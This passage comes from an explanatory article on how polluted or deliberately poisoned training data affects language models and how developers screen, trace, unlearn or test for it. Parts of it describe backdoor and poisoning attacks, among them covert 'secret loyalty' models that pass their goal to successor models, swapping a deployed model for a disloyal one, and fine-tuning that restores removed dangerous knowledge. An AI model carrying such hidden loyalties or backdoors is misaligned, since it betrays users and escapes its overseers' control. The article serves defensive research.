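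A document's source is an imperfect guide to its reliability, because a reliable site can repeat unreliable material. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* notes that Wikipedia articles have cited Pravda pages. A claim that enters the training data this way is recorded as coming from Wikipedia.

Records are more useful against someone who tampers with the data after collection, such as an employee or a hacker. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is mainly about this danger. Its worst case is a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances one person's interests and passes the same goal on to the models it helps to build. The research note distinguishes three levels of protection:

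- Plan A: the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from swapping it for another.
- Plan B: the company does the same without the record.
- Plan C: the company only audits the model. Forethought suspects that leading companies are currently at this level.

For Plans A and B, one team of researchers would try to poison a model and another would try to detect the poisoning, with each improving its methods in response to the other. Under Plan C, the easiest attack is probably to swap the deployed model for a disloyal one, which involves no data poisoning. Forethought therefore suggests building demonstrations of such models to press companies to improve their security. Forethought considers Plan A the best long-term solution but would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A, because it thinks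 companies would probably have only Plan B in place if extremely capable AI arrived within a few years. Forethought calls the note rough and assumes, in its catastrophic scenarios, that AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts.

### Limits on each source

A developer can also cap the number of documents from any one website. A cap of 1,000 would keep only 1,000 of the 40,000 pages on the Pravda network's English-language site. This should weaken the effect of a false claim that other pages contradict, but 1,000 documents are still four times as many as it took to create the gibberish backdoor.

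The cap would have to be under 100 to keep a single site below the number of documents that failed in that experiment. An attacker with several sites could still exceed that number, since 190 sites with 50 documents each could contribute 9,500. The cap therefore has to apply to all the sites under one owner, which requires good provenance records. The cap would also discard most of Wikipedia unless the developer made exceptions for trusted sites, and an attacker may be able to edit those sites.

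### Screening the documents

Even an imperfect screen makes an attack harder. If it catches a share $s$ of planted documents, the attacker needs to plant $1/(1-s)$ times as many to get the same number through. At a catch rate of 90%, the attacker has to plant 2,500 documents to get 250 into the corpus. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need nearly perfect catch rates because a small amount of poison is enough. This is true if the attacker can easily plant more documents, but if not, a screen that reduces 250 documents to 25 may well be enough.

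The share of poison that a screen catches varies greatly with the kind of data and attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a screen on 19 poisoned datasets of combined images and text. The screen caught at least 90% of the poison in each, while three older methods averaged between 7% and 47%. On one dataset it also removed 16% of the clean examples, which would be a large loss for a developer with little data.

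Methods for screening text have done worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and tried to find the poisoned ones using three anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. In most settings, these methods found none of them, because the poisoned examples looked like normal questions and answers on the subject.

A judge may do better if it first looks for a pattern across the dataset. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a screen in which a language model reads up to 1,000 examples, guesses what the poison may promote, and checks every example against that guess. In a stronger version, the researchers give the judge an exact description of the attack. Even so, according to the paper's subtitle, poisoning "can Survive Data-Level Defences". Subliminal learning is one reason to expect this, since no single example shows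 the trait.

Rewriting the corpus with a language model can also filter out some poison, though it works best against the crudest kinds. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting poisoned pages this way removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

### Searching for the trigger

If poison gets through, developers can look for the trigger in the trained model. Trying every possibility is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers, and testing a million a second would take about four years. Researchers have therefore developed methods to detect suspicious activity inside the model and reconstruct likely triggers from it.

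A trigger may also be a whole family of ordinary strings. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor in the largest model worked on 92.2% of prompts with strings from the poisoned data and on 92.0% of prompts with strings that weren't in it. A search for one strange phrase would miss such a trigger, and developers can't remove the strings from users' requests without making the agent less useful. Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical.

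Forethought asks whether developers could disable a trigger without finding it. They might plant ten triggers of their own, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it also learns to ignore the attacker's. Or they might teach the model a master password that overrides all other triggers, and include it in every conversation. Whether either method would work is an open research question. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives some reason for caution, since it notes that some backdoors have resisted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour).

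### Voting among separate models

Voting is the only one of these defences that can guarantee an answer without anyone recognising the poison. It works in three steps:

1. Assign each document to one of $k$ groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on the document's text.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Put each question to all the models and give the most common answer.

A planted document affects only the model trained on its group, so $N$ planted documents can change at most $N$ votes. Each changed vote can take one from the leading answer and give one to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The answer is therefore certain to be the same as it would have been without the poison if

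$$\text{votes for the winner} - \text{votes for the runner-up} > 2N.$$

The winner has to lead by more than 500 votes to withstand 250 planted documents, which takes at least 501 models even if they all agree. If 90% of them choose the winner and the rest choose the runner-up, the lead is 80% of the total, so it takes more than 625 models. If only 60% choose the winner, it takes more than 2,500.

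These numbers make the method impractical for large language models. The largest model in the 250-document experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those among 501 models would give each about 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Giving each model its own 260 billion tokens would take about 130 trillion, and all 501 large models would have to answer every question. Their answers also have to be directly comparable, which is easy for yes-or-no questions but not for essays.

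The guarantee assumes that a single planted document can take over a model, but the experiments suggest that it takes many more. If the data were split among ten models, 250 poisoned documents placed at random would put about 25 in each model's share, well below the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. A vote among so few models might therefore stop many attacks, although each model would train on only a tenth of the data and the developer would have no proof that the vote worked.

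Voting also doesn't correct errors that were already common. If 70% of the pages on lift give the equal-transit story, about 70% of the pages in each group will too, and all the models may give the same wrong answer.

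## Repairing a trained model and testing it

Developers often discover pollution only after they have trained the model. Correcting the data and starting again is expensive even for small models, so they usually try to repair the model they have. Tice and colleagues, for example, used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to pretrain each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models.

| Repair | What it needs | What it costs | How it usually fails |
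|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training on good examples | Correct answers or examples of good behaviour | A small fraction of pretraining | The old behaviour returns after further training or under unusual prompts |
| Tracing the fault and retraining | The original data and a way to rank documents by their effect | At least one pass over the data, then a new training run | It misses many of the responsible documents |
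| Unlearning | Examples of what the model should forget | Little computing | It hides the knowledge without removing it, or damages other abilities |

### Post-training on good examples

To repair a model by post-training, developers collect prompts that bring out the fault, write good responses, and train the model on them briefly. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The conversations came to about 4 billion training tokens, compared with 550 billion in pretraining.

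Post-training narrowed the gap between models that had read different things about AI in pretraining, but did not close it. Its safety examples were mostly about misuse and toxic language, while the test was about deception and seeking power. Examples closer to those behaviors might have narrowed the gap further.

Adding correct facts this way can also make a model produce more falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced a model's falsehoods but later increased them. And a developer can only write examples for faults that somebody has noticed, which is one reason planted backdoors can survive post-training.

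Even a successful repair may be shallow. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" around them, which a little more fine-tuning can remove.

### Drift back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation based on data compression. A model that gives a text a high probability can encode it in few bits, so training a model amounts to compressing its data. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it achieves the best overall compression by favouring the largest dataset.

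Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining corpus and a small alignment dataset, and then learns from a little new data. According to their theorem, the change in how well the model fits each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \times \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL},i} \approx \text{constant},$$

where $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL},i}$ is the change in the divergence between the model and that dataset. If the corpus is 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the new data disturb the alignment about 1,000 times as much as they disturb what the model learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

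Researchers first tested whether it is easier to move a model backwards than forwards. They fine-tuned three Llama models on data split into three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones (backwards) and earlier copies on answers from later ones (forwards). Training loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter model on one set of instructions, the loss was 0.159 going back from the second copy to the first and 0.202 going forwards. On another dataset, the losses were almost equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions use different answers as targets, so the backward loss may be lower simply because the earlier copy's answers are easier to predict.

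The second test is more relevant to repairs. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The models trained on more good examples started out better, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and those with more pretraining.

These results are better evidence that a few contrary examples can undo a repair than that the model is returning to its pretraining, because bad examples teach bad behaviour directly, whatever the pretraining corpus contained. The theorem also assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, and that the content within each dataset follows a particular distribution. Ji and colleagues did not follow any model through all of pretraining and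 alignment.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this theory and argues that the examples that conflict most with a repaired model's predictions contribute most to the return of the old behaviour. A company that adapts a repaired model to its own documents could leave out such examples, and should test again for the original fault afterwards.

### Tracing a fault to its documents

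Developers who know which documents caused a fault can remove them and retrain. To find these documents directly, they would have to retrain the model once without each document, which is impossible for a corpus of millions. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. For a training document $z$ and a faulty answer $z'$, it is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla\mathcal{L}(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z).$$

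The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ describes how the document pushes on the model's parameters. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how strongly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place, so multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives the change that the push would produce. Multiplying that change by the gradient for the faulty answer shows how much it affects the answer. A large positive value means that without the document, the model would be less likely to give the answer.

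For a model with 100 million parameters, $H$ has $10^{16}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training language models before that point. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on large networks.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations in a case where they knew which text was responsible:

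1. They trained a model on a full corpus and noted which facts it knew, such as the capital of Poland.
2. They removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of each fact, in this case Warsaw and Poland. If either name was rare enough, they also removed sentences that mentioned it alone.
3. They trained a second model on the rest.
4. They kept the facts that only the first model knew and checked how often the removed sentences appeared among the ten that each method ranked as most influential.

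At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. On Wikipedia text, the best figure was 26%, and 66% of the sentences that one method ranked highest mentioned only one part of the fact. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the method gave extra weight to very short texts. The methods did better on some points of grammar, with best results between 30% and 86%.

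These models were small and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, but studies of larger models have had similar trouble. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also cite Chang and colleagues, who found that a keyword search located documents stating a fact more reliably than an influence method did. A developer looking for pages with the equal-transit story should therefore start with a search. Influence methods are more useful for faults with no obvious keywords, such as a habit of flattering the user.

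Common errors are especially hard to trace. If a developer removes one of the 70 wrong pages about lift, the share of wrong pages falls from 70% to 69.7%. Each page alone has almost no influence on the model's answer, although together the pages determine it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) studied this with invented facts, which a model could learn only from the documents that state them, and found that repetition made tracing less accurate.

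Retraining a model without the obvious documents may not remove the fault. In the Wikipedia test by Sindlinger and colleagues, the first model answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported. The second model, trained without the text that the search had found, failed on 261 of these but still got about 60% right. It may have relied on sentences that the search missed, or guessed from related text. A model could learn the equal-transit story in the same way, from pages that mention a wing's longer upper surface without giving the whole argument.

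When someone has poisoned the data deliberately, developers have usually found only part of the bad data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that a retrained model is then no longer a gold standard, because the undiscovered part is still in the corpus. Suppose an attacker planted 250 documents, which was enough to create a backdoor in the experiments described earlier, and the developer finds 100. The new model will train on the other 150. In those experiments, 100 documents did not create a backdoor and nobody tested 150, so it is unclear whether the new model would have one.

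### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of particular data by changing the trained model directly. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and lowers the probability of the text that the model should forget. Another trains a copy of the model on that text until it has learned it too well, and then subtracts the change. If θ stands for the original parameters and $\theta_{\text{over}}$ for those of the overtrained copy, the new parameters are

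$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - (\theta_{\text{over}} - \theta).$$

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning methods tend to fail in one of two ways. Either a prompt that emphasises the right keywords brings the knowledge back, or the model also loses unrelated abilities.

Retraining a model on some of the facts it was made to forget can show whether a method removed the knowledge or only hid it. Suppose developers make a model forget 200 unrelated facts. A tester then retrains it on 100 of them and asks about the other 100. The retraining contained no information about those, so if the model answers correctly, it must have kept them. In tests of this kind on facts learned in pretraining, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method that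 left the model's other abilities intact.

Unlearned knowledge can also come back when no one is trying to recover it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, weakened unlearning, though less than retraining on the forgotten subject did. Newer methods are designed to prevent this, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes unlearning's lack of robustness as a critical problem.

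Unlearning has done no better with poisoned data. According to *Potion* (2024), Goel and colleagues tested leading methods on poisoned models after identifying only some of the poisoned data. Most failed, and the one that had limited success severely damaged the model.

Even perfect unlearning would be the wrong repair for many factual errors. Removing the equal-transit story from a model would not give it a correct explanation of how a wing works, and would leave it unable to explain to a student why the story is false.

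### Removing knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues compared suppressing knowledge after training with filtering it out beforehand. They wanted a model that lacked the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon, and used less dangerous biology as a substitute. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, the other filter used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training.

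For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains small additions to the network so that dangerous text no longer produces the internal activity it used to. They also tried a version with adversarial training. Before anyone tried to recover the dangerous knowledge, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well, and neither noticeably harmed unrelated abilities.

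They then fine-tuned all the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. So at least for this kind of knowledge, it was much harder to teach a model something new than to restore what circuit breaking had suppressed.

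The protection is still limited. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think getting expert text would be harder, since the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a helpful passage in the prompt.

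O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information. They had a model rewrite biology papers to include errors and added the results late in training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess the answers, and that the errors were too inconsistent for the models to form a coherent false belief.

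O'Brien and colleagues do not expect filtering to work as well for general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, as it does for precise knowledge. Such knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can behave badly without any special knowledge. Later experiments mostly fit this distinction. Token filtering removed medical knowledge effectively. Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline and improved behaviour more by adding good examples than by filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size, did not train the models as chatbots, and measured knowledge with fixed sets of questions.

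### Testing where the corpus is wrong

A developer who has repaired a model needs to know whether it now resembles the intended model or still predicts what its sources would write. Ordinary tests are bad at distinguishing the two. If the corpus is wrong on 2% of questions, a model that always answers correctly and one that always gives the corpus's answer will differ on only that 2%.

| Test | Intended model | Instrumental model |
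|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random questions, marked with the corpus's answers | 98% | 100% |
| 1,000 random questions, marked with correct answers | 100% | 98% |
| 200 questions on which the corpus is wrong, marked with correct answers | 100% | 0% |

The wrong model scores higher on the test when the answer key comes from the corpus, or when the people who write the key share the corpus's mistakes. A correct key puts the right model ahead, but only 20 of the 1,000 questions distinguish the two.

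Real models also make ordinary mistakes, which can hide such a small difference. Suppose each model makes random mistakes on 10% of questions. On the second test, the intended model's expected score is then 90% and the wrong model's is about 88.2%. The difference of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.4, so the wrong model could still score higher. Even with 2,400 questions, the difference would be only twice its standard error. On the 200 selected questions, the intended model would score about 90% and the wrong model close to zero.

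A developer can build such a disagreement test as follows:

1. Collect candidate errors from experts, published corrections and lists of common misconceptions, such as NASA's page on lift.
2. Search the corpus for each one and keep those where the wrong answer is more common than the right one.
3. Confirm the right answer from outside the corpus, for example with a measurement.
4. Ask each question in several neutral ways. "Is it a myth that air speeds up to meet the air below?" sounds like the start of a page that corrects the error, so an instrumental model may answer it correctly.
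5. Add questions on the same subjects where the popular answer is right. Air does move faster over the top of a wing, and a model that has learned to contradict every common belief will deny it.
6. Divide the errors by subject, and use one half for repairs and the other only for testing.

The last step matters because a model can learn corrections as a list of exceptions. If it explains lift correctly after post-training on lift but still repeats errors on subjects that post-training did not cover, the developer has fixed individual answers without changing how the model produces them.

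The test covers only errors that someone has found. Two teams can estimate how many remain by searching separately. Suppose one team finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so if it also found half of all errors, there are about 100. Together the teams have found 80, which leaves about 20. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams will tend to find the same easy errors. An error that every expert believes will be on neither list, so the instrumental model will repeat it and the test won't lower its score.

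### What happened to TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, the 2021 test of common misconceptions described earlier, was an early test of roughly this kind. Larger models generally did worse on it, as expected if they were better at imitating people. It is now mainly of historical interest, since recent models score close to people on a two-choice version and many of the correct answers can be guessed from their style.

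The TruthfulQA questions have also been public for years, and researchers use them for training as well as testing. Ji and colleagues, for example, used TruthfulQA as one of their fine-tuning datasets. A model trained on the questions may answer them correctly and still repeat other misconceptions.

Newer tests need protection against the same shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their four-choice biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that never shows the choices together and separately measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. A test of misconceptions could use both methods, with new questions that the developer keeps private.

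The 2025 *AI Index* report, quoted by Kalai and colleagues, observed that general tests of false statements "have struggled to gain traction". Tests on a single subject, like the autism questionnaire described earlier, may be more useful to a developer because experts can check both the right answers and the errors common in that field.

### Errors that remain with clean data

As noted at the start, a model can make errors even when its corpus contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks. One is to generate true statements. The other is to sort a list, half of it true statements and half random false ones, by whether the model gives each statement a high enough probability. Apart from some usually small correction terms, they prove that

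$$\text{error rate when generating} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when sorting}.$$

If a model makes mistakes on 10% of the statements when sorting them into true and false, at least about 20% of the statements it generates will be false. Nobody can tell true birthdays from false ones for people they have never heard of, which explains the birthday errors described earlier. The result applies to models whose probabilities match how often things occur in the corpus, which is the kind of model pretraining is meant to produce.

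*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the corpus, or about facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Factual errors are also not inevitable after post-training, because a model can learn to say that it doesn't know.

Most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that admits ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

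$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then lose six points on average by guessing, whereas under ordinary marking it would gain 0.3.

This works for gaps in a model's knowledge but not for errors stated confidently in the corpus. A model that matches the invented corpus gives the equal-transit story a probability of 0.7. It would decline to answer at a threshold of 0.9 but give the wrong answer at 0.5. If 95 of the 100 pages were wrong, it would give the wrong answer at either threshold.

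A disagreement test should record which wrong answer a model gives. If the model keeps giving the wrong answer that is common in the corpus, the developer needs to correct the data or add trusted examples. If its wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next, the model is probably guessing, and supplying the missing facts or rewarding it for answering "I don't know" would help more.
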